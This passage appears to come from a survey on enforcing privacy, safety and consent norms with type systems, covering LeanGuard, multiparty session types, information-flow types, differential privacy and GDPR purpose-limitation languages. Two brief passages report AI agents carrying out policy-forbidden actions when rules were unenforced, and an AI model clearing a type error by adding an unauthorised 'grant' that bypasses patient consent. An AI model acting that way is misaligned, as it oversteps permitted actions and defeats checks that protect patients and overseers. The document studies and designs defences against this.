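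*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI model less control over the evidence. The model writes no code and only proposes actions, such as exchanging a customer's order. A separate program checks each proposal against a policy written in Lean 4, a dependently typed language, before the action is carried out. The facts come from the company's database, so the model cannot satisfy a rule by asserting that the customer has agreed. The program refuses the action if data is missing or malformed, since a missing record could otherwise make a rule such as "the customer has not cancelled" appear to hold.

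Here the type checker verifies the decision procedure in advance, and each proposal then goes through an ordinary run-time check. Sankar and colleagues also run a script that rejects any of their theorems that depends on `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof) or on a nonstandard axiom. Even so, the guarantee holds only if the database reflects the real situation and every action with consequences passes through the check.

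### Approval by two people

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose before one of them gives it. A session type can describe this procedure if it covers several parties at once. In the protocol below, each nurse answers with the dose they approve, or 0 to refuse:

```
Ward   -> NurseA : Order(d : int)
Ward   -> NurseB : Order(e : int)
NurseA -> Pump   : Vote(p : Staff, a : int)
NurseB -> Pump   : Vote(q : Staff, b : int)
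choice at Pump
     Pump -> Ward : Release(r : int)
  or Pump -> Ward : Refuse()
```

This is a global type. A tool derives a separate type for each party from it, so a checker can examine each program by itself. Nurse B's program, for instance, must receive an order, send a vote and stop. According to *A Synthetic Reconstruction of Multiparty Session Types (with Appendix)* (2025), this kind of typing guarantees safety and liveness, so the required messages eventually arrive. But in a hospital, the program can't send a vote until the nurse has made one.

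The checker rejects code for the pump that releases the drug after only one vote. But ordinary session types, as Baltazar, Mostrous and Vasconcelos (2012), in *Linearly Refined Session Types*, point out, do not specify anything about the exchanged values beyond their basic type. The pump could therefore release 3,000 mg after two votes for 300 mg, or release the drug after two refusals. A condition on the release prevents both:

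```
Pump -> Ward : Release(r : int{0 < r && r = a && r = b && p != q})
```

Zhou, Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *Statically Verified Refinements for Multiparty Protocols*, built a tool that checks such conditions with the language F* and an SMT solver. Their example is a guessing game in which the referee may announce a win only if the guess equals the secret number. The tool includes each option's condition in its type. When the condition is false, the type is empty, so the program cannot take that option.

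Suppose the programmer of the pump writes:

```
if (a == b) { Release(a) } else { Refuse() }
```

The checker rejects this code because equal votes don't prove that two different nurses approved. Both nurses may have refused (`a` and `b` are both 0), or one nurse may have voted twice (`p` equals `q`).

Conditions also affect which messages a protocol needs. *Design-by-Contract for Flexible Multiparty Session Protocols* (Gheri, Lanese and colleagues, 2022) uses conditions for rules such as allowing a customer at most three failed logins. It requires the party responsible for a condition to have the information to satisfy it. The pump, for example, could not guarantee that `r` equals `d`, because the ward sends `d` only to nurse A, so the votes have to include the dose. The paper also excludes protocols whose conditions can become impossible to satisfy partway through.

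A program receives a message as data from the network, without proof that it meets the sender's conditions. In the tool by Zhou, Ferreira and colleagues, the generated code uses the F* keyword `assume` to treat those conditions as met without testing them. Suppose the protocol requires each nurse's program to send either 0 or the dose that the ward ordered. The pump's program then treats the number it receives as meeting this requirement. That is reasonable if the nurse's program has passed the same checker, but not if the nurse uses an old, unchecked app. The condition on `Release` is safer because the pump compares numbers that it has received.

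An approval should also count only once, as it does with a linear type. Baltazar and colleagues extend this to the conditions in a session type, treating them as resources that a program uses up. Sankar and colleagues get a similar effect at run time by making a customer's confirmation valid only once and only for one exact proposal. Their program also records an action before carrying it out, so an agent that gets no reply can't repeat a single-use action while the outcome is unknown.

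### Did the second nurse read the order?

The checker can establish that the pump waits for two votes, but not that nurse B read the order before voting. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) suggests that the difference matters. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital's rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. In 92.5% of these cases, one nurse shared information that could influence the other. Only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. A pump that required two votes would presumably have released the drug in nearly all of the 3,563 cases.

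Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check without having to (odds ratio 0.71), but double-checks the hospital required had no significant association with fewer errors. The study was observational, so these cases may have differed in other ways. Still, the result weakens the case for using session types here, because they can only make the second check compulsory.

In the simulation reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check, and 48% checked the dose. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and finish before looking at the first nurse's result.

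A protocol can support this recommendation. In the protocol above, the ward sends the order to each nurse separately, and neither nurse's program sends its vote to the other. The order could also contain only the drug and the patient's weight, so that each nurse has to calculate the dose. The pump would then compare two calculations, and a nurse who had not read the order would probably enter the wrong number. But nurse B can still ask nurse A for the answer, and the protocol cannot prevent this.

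### Why these norms fit

The dose limit, the film rule and the double-check all govern actions that software carries out or can block. They use quantities that people already agree how to measure, such as weight in kilograms and age in years. They also rely on a known list of patients, parents and staff. If the video service's records don't include a grandmother who has custody of a child, her permission has no effect.

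Written policies usually contain other norms too. Sankar and colleagues took a benchmark's customer-service policies for a retailer, an airline and a telecom company, and formalised the parts that software could enforce as 45 rules. AI agents carried out at least 33 actions that the rules forbid when the rules were not enforced, and none when they were. But a language model that compared the agents' behaviour with the full policies still found violations in 5.6% of conversations where the rules were enforced, down from 9.7% without them. The model's judgements are approximate, but some of the remaining violations probably concern norms outside the 45 rules.

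Another of their experiments shows why the action has to be observable. About 13% of the calls their system blocked in that experiment used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands, so it had to block these calls whether or not they were harmful.

The FDA label has the same mixture. Next to the limit of 75 mg per kilogram, it tells doctors to "use caution" in patients with liver disease, alcoholism or chronic malnutrition. For severe kidney impairment, it adds that longer intervals and a lower daily total "may be warranted". The label defines severe kidney impairment by a number, so a program can detect it and alert a doctor, but it gives no number for the lower dose. A programmer who wants to write that limit as a type has to get that number from somebody else.

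## Can secrecy be guaranteed by types?

A function that requires evidence before it opens a record controls who can read the record, but not where the text goes next. A doctor's program could lawfully read a diagnosis and then copy it into an appointment list posted in the waiting room. To keep the diagnosis secret, a checker has to track it through the whole program.

### Labels and branches

In an information-flow type system, each variable's type includes a label, such as `secret` or `public`. Code may copy public data into a secret variable, but not secret data into a public one. Any result calculated from secret data is also secret, so joining a patient's secret diagnosis to a ward number doesn't make the diagnosis public.

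These rules are not enough, because a program can reveal a secret without copying it:

```
secret hiv : Bool
public msg : Int = 0
if hiv { msg = 1 }
print(msg)
```

The program puts only the constants 0 and 1 into `msg`, but anyone who sees the output learns the test result. Researchers call this an *implicit flow*. To catch it, the checker also labels places in the code. It marks everything inside a branch with a secret condition as secret and rejects any assignment to a public variable there.

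### Two runs

The property that these rules protect is noninterference: secret inputs make no difference to public outputs. If P(x, y) is the public output of a program with public input *x* and secret input *y*, noninterference means:

```
for all x, y₁, y₂:   P(x, y₁) = P(x, y₂)
```

The HIV program fails because it prints 1 for one value of the secret and 0 for the other. *Dependent Type Theory for Verification of Information Flow and Access Control Policies* (Nanevski, Banerjee and Garg, 2013) compares two such runs and defines data as public if it is known to have the same value in both.

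No single run violates noninterference. A program that always prints 0 is harmless, and its output is the same as the HIV program's output for a patient without the virus. A specification that lists the permitted single runs therefore cannot express secrecy, as Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) explain in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*. When `hiv` is false, the HIV program skips the assignment, so a monitor that looks for forbidden assignments finds none, although the printed 0 still reveals the result.

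Ordinary types have the same limitation. The refinement type `int[v | v == 0 || v == 1]` describes the values that `msg` can have in any one run, but it can't require `msg` to have the same value in another run with a different secret. Labels get around this with a cautious approximation. If no public variable ever depends on secret data or a secret branch, two runs can't differ in public. The price is that the checker rejects some harmless code:

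```
if hiv { msg = 1 } else { msg = 1 }
```

### Releasing a secret on purpose

Noninterference is too strict for most real norms. It forbids the message "wrong password" because the message depends on the password, and after one wrong guess at a four-digit code, an attacker has 9,999 possibilities left instead of 10,000. It also forbids publishing a hospital's average length of stay, because the average changes if one patient's stay changes.

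Practical languages therefore allow *declassification*, in which a program deliberately makes secret data public. Such a program no longer satisfies noninterference, so programmers need another way to specify what must stay secret. Nanevski and colleagues provide one in Relational Hoare Type Theory (RHTT), an extension of the proof assistant Coq. Its central type is `STsec A (p, q)`, where `A` is the type of the result. The precondition `p` describes the memory before a run, and code may only access memory that `p` covers or that the code creates, which makes `p` suitable for access rules. The postcondition `q` relates the results and memory of two runs, so it can express secrecy.

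Their main example is a module that stores a salary and a password. Simplified, one of its functions has this type:

```
declassify : (guess : String) -> (ok : Bool)
    where  ok₁ = ok₂   and   (ok₁ -> salary₁ = salary₂)
```

The subscripts stand for the two runs. The first condition makes the yes-or-no answer public. The second makes the salary public if the answer is yes. The function doesn't return the salary. Other code can fetch it with `read_salary` at any time, but until a guess succeeds, that code can't prove that anything it computes from the salary is public. The type doesn't limit the number of guesses, so a caller could try all 10,000 codes unless the module also counts attempts.

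Access can change over time too. In an extended version of the module, `read_salary` requires proof that the salary is currently readable. The function `grant` supplies this proof, and `revoke` withdraws it.

The module can also let a function read the salary on the condition that the function stores nothing that depends on it. In the example, a tax function may read the salary and keep a count of its own calls. A version that leaks the salary stores two numbers whose difference is the count. On each call, it adds the salary plus 1 to the first number and the salary to the second. The difference is still correct, but anyone can learn the salary by comparing the second number before and after a call. This version doesn't type-check, because two runs with different salaries would leave different numbers in memory.

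This precision takes work because people have to write the proofs. For a short program with nested branches on a secret, Nanevski and colleagues needed 36 lines of code, mostly annotations, and 44 lines of proof.

### Letting a solver check the policy

*Enforcing Information Flow Policies with Type-Targeted Program Synthesis* (Polikarpova, Yang and colleagues, 2016) uses refinement types to avoid manual proofs. It starts from a real leak in EDAS, a system for managing academic conferences. Before decisions were public, authors could see a list of their submitted papers. Two papers had the status "awaiting notification", but the page showed a conference session for only one of them. The program looked up sessions only for accepted papers, so the authors could work out both decisions. This was an implicit flow, since the word "accepted" appeared nowhere on the page.

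In their language, Lifty, the type of a paper's status includes a condition on who may see it and when:

```
status : Paper -> Status visible when phase == Done
```

Wherever the program displays something, an SMT solver checks that the condition holds for that viewer at that moment. The condition fails in the EDAS code, so Lifty reports a type error at the line that fetches the status. It then repairs the code by inserting a check. Until the decisions are out, the program uses `NoDecision` instead of the real status, so it doesn't look up the session. Lifty took 26 seconds to generate the repairs for the largest of three case studies. The conditions must be written in a logic the solver can decide, so Lifty covers fewer policies than RHTT.

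### Who controls the release?

Attackers may be able to influence what a program releases. Suppose a program publishes `u * s`, where `s` is secret and `u` comes from an untrusted source. If `u` is normally 0, an observer learns nothing about `s`, but an attacker who sets `u` to 1 learns all of it. Secrecy therefore depends on *integrity*, the requirement that untrusted data doesn't influence trusted computations. *The Duality of Information Flow* (Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich, 2026) handles secrecy and integrity in a single type system, because separate ones duplicate the reasoning and complicate specifications.

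Kanniwadi and Myers prove a theorem about such programs and check it in the proof assistant Rocq. They consider an attacker who can read every public variable and change every untrusted one at any time. If the program is well typed, this attacker can achieve no more than an attacker who can act only where the program deliberately releases secret data or accepts untrusted data. Reviewers of generated code could therefore concentrate on those places, which are usually a small part of a program, but they would still have to judge whether each release is right.

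### Differential privacy

A hospital may want to publish the average length of stay without letting anyone work out an individual patient's stay. Nanevski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reason about whether averages allow such inferences. *Differential privacy* addresses this problem by adding random noise to the answer. Each person's data can then make only a small difference to the result, and a number, ε (epsilon), defines how small.

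A randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *b* and *b′* that differ in one row and any set S of possible outputs:

```
Pr[M(b) in S]  <=  e^ε · Pr[M(b′) in S]
```

*Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (Reed and Pierce, 2010) gives the example of a patient who fears that the result of a hospital query will lead an insurer to turn them down. If ε is 0.1, including their data can multiply the probability of being turned down by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, so a risk of 5% could rise to about 5.5%. If ε were 0, no row could make any difference, which is noninterference again.

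The amount of noise depends on the query's *sensitivity*, the most that one row can change the true answer. A count of patients over 40 has a sensitivity of 1. A query that returns 1,000 if John Doe is over 40 and 0 otherwise has a sensitivity of 1,000. The standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a scale of sensitivity divided by ε. If ε is 0.1, the scale is 10 for the count, which hardly matters among thousands of patients. For the query about John Doe, the scale is 10,000, which makes answers of 0 and 1,000 hard to tell apart.

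Reed and Pierce designed a language whose type checker works out sensitivity:

```
size : Database ⊸ Real
```

Here the arrow means that the function has a sensitivity of 1, so its output never changes by more than its input. The arrow comes from linear logic, because sensitivity behaves like a count of uses. Since `x + x` uses `x` twice, it has a sensitivity of 2. When one function feeds into another, their sensitivities multiply, so `3 * (5 * x) + 8` has a sensitivity of 15. Random results have their own type, with a distance between probability distributions based on the definition of differential privacy. A function from databases to random results that has a sensitivity of 1 is therefore ε-differentially private.

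In that language, the numbers in types are constants, which is a problem for programs that repeat a step a variable number of times. For example, *k*-means finds clusters in data by improving a guess over several rounds, and each round of the private version adds 3ε to the privacy loss. The checker could handle a program with exactly two rounds, for a total of 6ε, but not one that takes the number of rounds as an input. *Linear Dependent Types for Differential Privacy* (Gaboardi, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2013) adds dependent types, so the type can give the loss as 3*i*ε for *i* rounds.

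### Two queries on one budget

These languages don't let programs change data in memory, but much of the software that publishes private statistics does. Abuah (2026), in *Forte*, extends sensitivity types to Rust, a language in which a program can change data through a reference only while no other reference to it is in use. One example publishes the total age and total income of the people in a table. In simplified notation:

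```
publish(ages, incomes, budget)        requires budget >= 2
  (b1, b2)     = split(budget, 1)
  ageTotal     = sum(ages, 0, 125)
  noisyAges    = addNoise(ageTotal, b1, 125)
  incomeTotal  = sum(incomes, 0, 200000)
  noisyIncomes = addNoise(incomeTotal, b2, 200000)
```

The function `sum` limits each age to between 0 and 125, so replacing one person changes the total by at most 125. For incomes, the maximum change is 200,000. The program uses an ε of 1 for each total, so the scale of the noise equals this maximum change, called the sensitivity.

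Replacing one person can multiply the probability of any particular noisy age or income total by at most e^1. The program draws the two amounts of noise independently, so the probability of a particular pair of results is the product of their separate probabilities, and it changes by a factor of at most e^1 · e^1 = e^2. The exponents add, so the program's privacy loss is at most 1 + 1 = 2.

The checker rejects the program if its type declares a privacy loss of 1.5, if the noise for the ages has a scale of 124, or if the program publishes the exact age total. Code can't copy the privacy budget, so using the same part of it twice is also a compile-time error. In a run on 1,000 invented people, the noisy income total was off by 72,359, or about 72 per person.

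Checks like these are useful because people get sensitivities wrong, and the output of a program with too little noise looks normal. OpenDP, a widely used open-source library, relies on 68 sensitivity claims for its data transformations, but Abuah found written proofs for only 14.

### Choosing epsilon

A type can enforce a value of ε, but it can't determine the right one. Reed and Pierce assume that someone has already chosen an appropriate value. For the patient with a 5% risk that an insurer will turn them down, an ε of 1 allows the risk to rise to almost 14%, and an ε of 2 allows it to rise to 37%. The program compiles with either value, so the hospital and its patients have to decide whether better statistics are worth the added risk.

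People also have to decide what one row represents. If each row is a hospital visit, ε limits what the results reveal about a single visit, and the limit for a patient with ten visits is 10ε. Abuah's program also publishes the exact number of people without using any of the privacy budget, because it treats two databases as neighbours only if they have the same number of rows. This is reasonable for a census table, but at an HIV clinic a person's presence in the table is secret, so the count needs noise too.

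The privacy budget eventually runs out. Reed and Pierce conclude that the database must then be destroyed, since enough noisy answers to the same question reveal the true answer. A hospital can't destroy its patient records, so it would have to stop answering queries or accept a weaker guarantee.

A government can also reject this kind of protection. Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that a new order bans the US Census Bureau from using noise to protect people's privacy in its statistics. Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families warned in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that the restrictions could reduce the data available for health policy research.

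### What the types leave out

All these guarantees cover only some of what an observer can notice. *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) describes a query that adds 0 to its result for every row but pauses for a second when it reaches an embarrassing record. The delay reveals that the record exists, even though the result contains no information about anyone. The attack worked on two systems that accepted queries from outsiders.

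Refusing a query with the message "budget exceeded" can also leak information if the amount of budget the query uses depends on the data. Types prevent this because the checker calculates that amount before the program reads any data. To stop timing attacks, Haeberlen and colleagues divide each query into steps that handle one row each. Every step takes a fixed time and returns a default value if it doesn't finish in that time. They assume the attacker is at the other end of a network and can't measure the computer's power use.

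Computer arithmetic creates further channels. Some processors take longer to calculate with extremely small numbers, so the values a query produces can affect its running time. Because computers round numbers, some noisy answers are possible for one database but not for its neighbour. Anyone who sees such an answer can rule the neighbour out.

Abuah's guarantee doesn't cover rounding or noise generation, and it assumes a programmer who is honest but makes mistakes. The Scala system for AI agents by Odersky and colleagues doesn't rely on the author being honest. RHTT's guarantee is also limited, because its postconditions apply only when both runs finish. A program that loops forever for HIV-positive patients can satisfy its type even though it reveals their status.

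### Is privacy the same as secrecy?

Even a type system that closed every channel would protect only secrecy, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum distinguishes from privacy. Under her theory of *contextual integrity*, privacy requires information to flow according to the norms of the context in which people shared it. These norms depend on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as confidentiality.

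On this view, revealing a secret can respect privacy. Nobody objects when a family doctor refers a patient to a surgeon and passes on the diagnosis. Labels can allow this if there is a separate label for each recipient, instead of only "secret" and "public".

The opposite case is harder for types. Suppose a program collects a nurse's address, car registration and working hours from public sources and sends them to a violent former partner. Every input is public, so the program satisfies noninterference and compiles. It still seriously violates the nurse's privacy. According to contextual integrity, this is because the program moved each fact out of the setting in which people had made it available. The definition of differential privacy doesn't mention the recipient either. A noisy table of HIV rates by street has the same ε whether the hospital gives it to epidemiologists or to an insurer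 that raises premiums for the whole street.

Secrecy is therefore only part of privacy, but types can express more of Nissenbaum's theory than two labels can. In most label systems, if patients' data may flow to the doctor and the doctor's data may flow to an employer, then patients' data may also flow to the employer. *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* (2026) describes a type system without this rule. The system records every source that may have influenced a variable, so a policy can let the employer receive the doctor's own data but not the patients'.

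A dependent type could go further and require evidence that a flow is appropriate, given the sender, the recipient, the subject and the kind of information. The terms of the flow are difficult to enforce because many of them, such as confidentiality and limits on what the recipient may use the data for, apply after the data arrives. Even if a type stops the surgeon's program from forwarding the diagnosis, the surgeon can still tell a neighbour.

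## How much of purpose limitation and consent can a type checker enforce?

The principle of purpose limitation in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what organisations may use personal data for, even if they obtained it properly. Article 5(1)(b) of the regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires them to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in a way incompatible with those purposes.

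Consent is one of several grounds for processing data. Article 7 gives each person the "right to withdraw his or her consent at any time" and requires that it be "as easy to withdraw as to give consent." Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. Under Recital 32, part of the explanatory text before the articles, people should consent to each purpose when their data is used for several.

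Types written for the current GDPR may need revision if the regulation is amended. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 on a position for negotiating amendments.

Purpose limitation is different from secrecy. Suppose Alice tells a hospital her symptoms and weight so that it can diagnose her. A program shows both to a doctor for the diagnosis. Later, the program shows the same data to the same doctor, who is now choosing patients for an advertisement for the hospital's weight-loss clinic. The data, sender and recipient are the same, so a type system for noninterference has to accept both flows or reject both, even though the diagnosis can be lawful and the advertising unlawful under the GDPR.

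Alice also agrees to let a research institute use her weight in a trial, but later changes her mind. Three recent type systems can represent parts of this case, and the papers presenting them all use hospitals as examples.

### Purposes as typestate

Montas, Gollamudi and colleagues (2026), in *A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming*, describe PurPL, a language in which the type of each piece of data includes the purposes it may serve. In simplified notation:

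```
diagnose  (s : Text {Diagnosis | others})
advertise (s : Text {Marketing | others})

symptoms : Text {Diagnosis}

diagnose(symptoms)      // compiles
advertise(symptoms)     // type error
```

The name `others` stands for any other purposes. Without it, `diagnose` would accept only data whose set of purposes is exactly `{Diagnosis}`, so it would reject symptoms that Alice had also released for research.

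The set of purposes is a typestate, because two operations change it. If `x` has the set π, the rules are:

```
x.grant(p)      afterwards x has  π ∪ {p}
x.revoke(p)     afterwards x has  π without p
```

A method can also change the purposes of its arguments. In the trial, `endTrial` removes the purpose `Trial` and keeps the rest:

```
enroll   (w : Int {Trial | others})
endTrial (w : Int {Trial | others} => {others})

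weight.grant(Trial)
enroll(weight)          // compiles
endTrial(weight)
enroll(weight)          // type error
```

If Alice withdraws consent earlier, `weight.revoke(Trial)` has the same effect on later calls. The first call to `enroll` remains valid, which fits the rule that withdrawal doesn't affect earlier processing.

In an example from Montas and colleagues, a patient agrees to share their obesity status with a research institute, but the code mistakenly sends the patient's record of sexually transmitted diseases. Both values are stored as whole numbers, so an ordinary type checker would accept the code. PurPL rejects it because the patient has not released the disease record for the trial.

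The rule in Recital 32 also has a direct counterpart. Suppose `enroll` passes the patient's identifier to a method that issues a press release and requires the purpose `Press`. The checker rejects `enroll` unless its own type demands both `Trial` and `Press`, so its callers need both permissions. (Montas and colleagues quote the recital as "Article (32)", but the actual Article 32 is about security.)

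Purposes can have states of their own: not yet active, active, suspended or terminated. If the trial's certification expires, the program can suspend `Trial`, and calls to `enroll` don't compile until another call reactivates `Trial`.

When a program branches, the checker keeps only the purposes that both branches leave in place. If one branch grants `Trial` and the other doesn't, the data lacks `Trial` afterwards. The checker can't combine the states of a purpose in this way, because there is no state between "active" and "suspended". PurPL therefore requires both branches to leave each purpose in the same state.

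So far the evidence consists of small examples. Montas and colleagues implemented the type checker in Haskell and ran it on the programs in their paper and a few others, including a social network that must not show advertisements to a user who has refused them. It accepted and rejected these programs as intended. They have not yet proved any theorems about PurPL or systematically studied its usability. They hope to prove that no well-typed program uses data for an undeclared purpose, but their own counterexamples show that the present version does not guarantee this.

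### PurPL's gaps

One counterexample is an implicit flow, like the program that revealed an HIV test through a branch. Here a patient's marital status must not appear in a press release:

```
married : Bool {Insurance}
copy    : Bool {Press}

if married { copy = true } else { copy = false }
publish(copy)
```

PurPL accepts this because the constants `true` and `false` may serve any purpose. Montas and colleagues regard purpose types and information-flow types as complementary and plan to combine them.

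Another problem is aliasing, where two names refer to the same object:

```
b = a
a.revoke(Press)
publish(b)
```

The `revoke` changes the type of `a` but not the type of `b`, so the program compiles and publishes data after Alice has withdrawn consent. Typestate had the same problem with the old name of a closed file. Montas and colleagues suggest controlling aliases as Rust does, but this would not help with copies of the data, such as Alice's weight in a backup or a spreadsheet. She withdraws consent for the information wherever the hospital keeps it, but `revoke` applies to only one variable.

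PurPL also doesn't restrict who may call `grant`. The research institute's code could release the disease record to itself:

```
diseases.grant(Trial)
enroll(diseases)
```

An AI model generating code can clear a type error for a missing purpose by adding a `grant`, and the program then compiles even though nobody asked the patient. Montas and colleagues propose that the checker track on whose authority each piece of code runs, so that only the hospital, acting on the patient's request, could release the record. Until checkers do this, somebody has to review every `grant` or keep the operation out of generated code, as Zhou and colleagues do with the constructors for trusted data.

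Even an honest `grant` often depends on something the checker can't know, such as whether Alice ticks a box:

```
if ticked { weight.grant(Trial) }
enroll(weight)          // type error
```

The error is correct, because Alice may not have ticked the box. Under PurPL's rules, the code should compile if the programmer moves the call to `enroll` inside the branch. But hospitals often collect consent in a different program, weeks before they use the data.

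Montas and colleagues plan to handle such cases with *gradual typing*, which postpones a check when the types don't contain enough information. The programmer would give `weight` an unknown set of purposes, written `*`. The call to `enroll` would then compile, and the compiler would insert a test just before it. The program would continue if Alice had ticked the box and stop with an error otherwise.

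This would change PurPL considerably, because the inserted tests would need information that the compiler can currently delete. Purposes, `grant` and `revoke` have no effect at run time, so the compiler can remove them all once the program has passed the checker. Deleting a `grant` also leaves no record of it, and Article 7(1) requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that a person consented.

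### Consent checked before a method starts

Baramashetru, Giannini and colleagues (2025) designed their language TyPAOL for people who give and withdraw consent while a program is running. Each consent specifies who may act, what they may do and for which purposes:

```
alice.addCon({Institute}, {use, collect, transfer}, {Trial})
```

An organisation can do four things with data: use it, collect it in a temporary variable, store it for longer or transfer it to another object in the program. Personal data carries a tag that lists the people it concerns and the purposes it may serve. When code combines data about two people, as in couples therapy, the result's tag lists both of them, and both must have consented.

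The language's predecessor checked consent at every step. A method could therefore begin its work and then stop halfway because it lacked permission for the next step. TyPAOL's type checker goes through each method in advance and works out which permissions it will need. For example, a method at the research institute might look like this:

```
analyse(w : Int#) {
  local = w               // use, collect
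  lab ! compare(local)    // use, transfer
  this.saved = local      // use, collect, store
}
```

The `#` marks personal data, and `lab ! compare` calls a method of another object. Before `analyse` starts, the run-time system compares the list of permissions with Alice's current consent. Her consent above doesn't include `store`, so the method waits in a queue. It can start if she later adds that permission.

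The compiler accepts `analyse` whatever Alice has agreed to, but it rejects code that puts personal data into a variable for ordinary data, where the data would escape the consent checks. The type system thus ensures that the list of run-time checks is complete, and the run-time system performs those checks.

Baramashetru and colleagues prove that, with this division of labour, a method that has started in a well-typed program never stops halfway for lack of consent. It can always take its next step unless it is waiting for a result from another method. They also provide a proof-of-concept type checker and interpreter. Their examples, like those for PurPL, are small.

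The proof depends on consent staying the same while a method relies on it. TyPAOL therefore doesn't start a method that changes Alice's consent, such as a withdrawal, until any running method that depends on that consent has finished. A delay of a few milliseconds is harmless, but a two-day statistical analysis could hold up a right that Alice may exercise "at any time". To avoid this, a programmer would have to split the analysis into short methods.

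Checking the whole method in advance can also block a withdrawal of consent. Suppose a method first withdraws Alice's consent to transfers and then, by mistake, transfers her weight data. The checker records that the transfer comes after the withdrawal, so the run-time system finds that the permission will be missing and doesn't start the method. As a result, neither the transfer nor the withdrawal happens. Putting each withdrawal in its own method would be safer.

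TyPAOL shares PurPL's problem with false consent. In one example, a `Doctor` method calls `alice.addCon`, and the core language doesn't confirm that Alice agreed. Baramashetru and colleagues suggest adding an authentication step. Because the checker already identifies which consents a method will change, the program could ask the people concerned before the method starts.

The advertisement for the weight-loss clinic shows another weakness of TyPAOL, which attaches purposes to data and consents but doesn't check what a method is for. If the program treats the marketing department as a separate organisation, the department has no consent from Alice and its methods don't start. But if the department's code runs on behalf of the hospital, Alice's consent for healthcare covers any method that uses data tagged `Healthcare`.

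PurPL does attach purposes to methods, but the programmer chooses them. If someone declared that `advertise` needs data for `Diagnosis`, the call with Alice's symptoms would compile. In both languages, the checker only compares purpose labels.

### A purpose as a protocol

Vanezi, Kouzapas and Philippou (2026), in *Multiparty Session Types for GDPR Purpose Compliance*, instead define a purpose by the steps that carry it out. Their main example is a diagnosis. Leaving out some administrative data and an optional laboratory test, the protocol is:

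```
Patient   -> symptoms  : write
Patient   -> Nurse     : reference to symptoms
symptoms  -> Nurse     : read
Nurse     -> Doctor    : reference to symptoms
symptoms  -> Doctor    : read
Doctor    -> diagnosis : write
Doctor    -> Nurse     : reference to diagnosis
Nurse     -> Patient   : reference to diagnosis
```

The lower-case names are stores of personal data. The parties send each other references to the stores, not the data itself. Each attempt to read or write a store is a separate step, so a party can pass on a reference without reading the data. The protocol can also require that a party read data without the patient's identity, for example if the nurse needs the symptoms but not the name.

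As with the two nurses and the pump, this is a global type from which each party gets its own local type. The doctor's program must receive the reference, read the symptoms, write a diagnosis and send a reference to the diagnosis. If the nurse's program also sends the reference to the marketing department, the checker rejects the program, because the nurse's type contains no such step. The programmer can't avoid the rejection by renaming the marketing department's purpose.

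The types can also catch data use that achieves nothing. In one example, Vanezi and colleagues' type system rejects the doctor's program because it reads the symptoms and then stops without writing a diagnosis. Access to the symptoms was justified only as part of producing a diagnosis. A system of labels would probably accept the program, since it reads only what the protocol allows.

They prove two theorems. The first, *subject reduction*, is that a well-typed system takes only steps its purpose allows and remains well typed after each one. The second, *purpose fidelity*, is that a well-typed system can always continue when its purpose prescribes another step, so it never gets stuck partway. No tool performs these checks yet. The theory currently covers one session at a time and a fixed collection of stores, whereas a hospital handles many patients at once and creates new records every day.

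The diagnosis protocol has no step for withdrawing consent. If Alice withdraws after the nurse has read her symptoms, a nurse's program that stops at that point fails to type-check, for the same reason as the doctor's program that stopped early. To honour a right to withdraw at any time, the protocol's designers would have to add an exit before every later step, and messages notifying each party with work left to do. This is possible, but it would make the eight-line protocol much longer.

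The type checker also doesn't check the content of the messages. The doctor's program must write a value of type "diagnostic report", but the report could be an advertisement for the weight-loss clinic. In the example that Vanezi and colleagues classify as compliant, the doctor's program writes the same constant, `diagn_1`, whether or not there was a laboratory test. This simplification is reasonable in a model of data flows, but it means that the checker cannot distinguish two purposes with the same sequence of steps. For example, a doctor who reads symptoms to recommend a sponsor's drug can follow the protocol for diagnosis exactly.

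Still, a reviewer can learn much more from a protocol than from a label. A patient or a regulator can read the eight lines and ask why the nurse needs to see the symptoms, a question that the word `Diagnosis` in a type doesn't prompt.

### Enforcement at run time

The alternative is to leave the types alone and supervise the program while it runs. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR*, do this for web applications. They write parts of the GDPR in a temporal logic, and a separate program called an enforcer compares events with the formulas. In words, the formula for purpose limitation forbids an application to use data for a purpose unless one of two conditions holds:

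- The person has consented to that use of the data and has not revoked the consent since.
- The application has claimed another legal ground for using the data.

If neither holds, the enforcer suppresses the use. Alice can withdraw her consent on a web page, and the next output that would have used her weight for the trial doesn't appear.

This approach handles several of PurPL's gaps well. The system gives every input a unique tag and passes it on to everything the input influences, including variables it affects through a branch. Withdrawing consent therefore also applies to copies and derived data. The enforcer uses the consents people have actually given, so the checker doesn't need to predict them. The enforcer can also trigger actions such as erasing data when a person requests it, which a type checker can't do because it finishes before any request arrives.

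The evidence is also stronger than for the type systems. Hublet and colleagues rebuilt three applications, including a manager for health records. Less than 10% of the application code dealt specifically with privacy. Ordinary requests took under 75 milliseconds, at most about ten times as long as in versions without privacy enforcement. The system covers at least part of the GDPR articles cited in 66% of the violations listed on a website that tracks fines, so it could have prevented at most 66% of those violations.

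In an experiment reported in *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025), sixty students added privacy rules to an event-management application twice, once by hand and once with a tool that generates run-time checks from a model of the data and its purposes. With the tool, they needed 33% less time and wrote one-eighth as much code, and their applications were on average 64% less prone to privacy violations. The type systems need a similar experiment to measure whether they also save programmers time and reduce violations.

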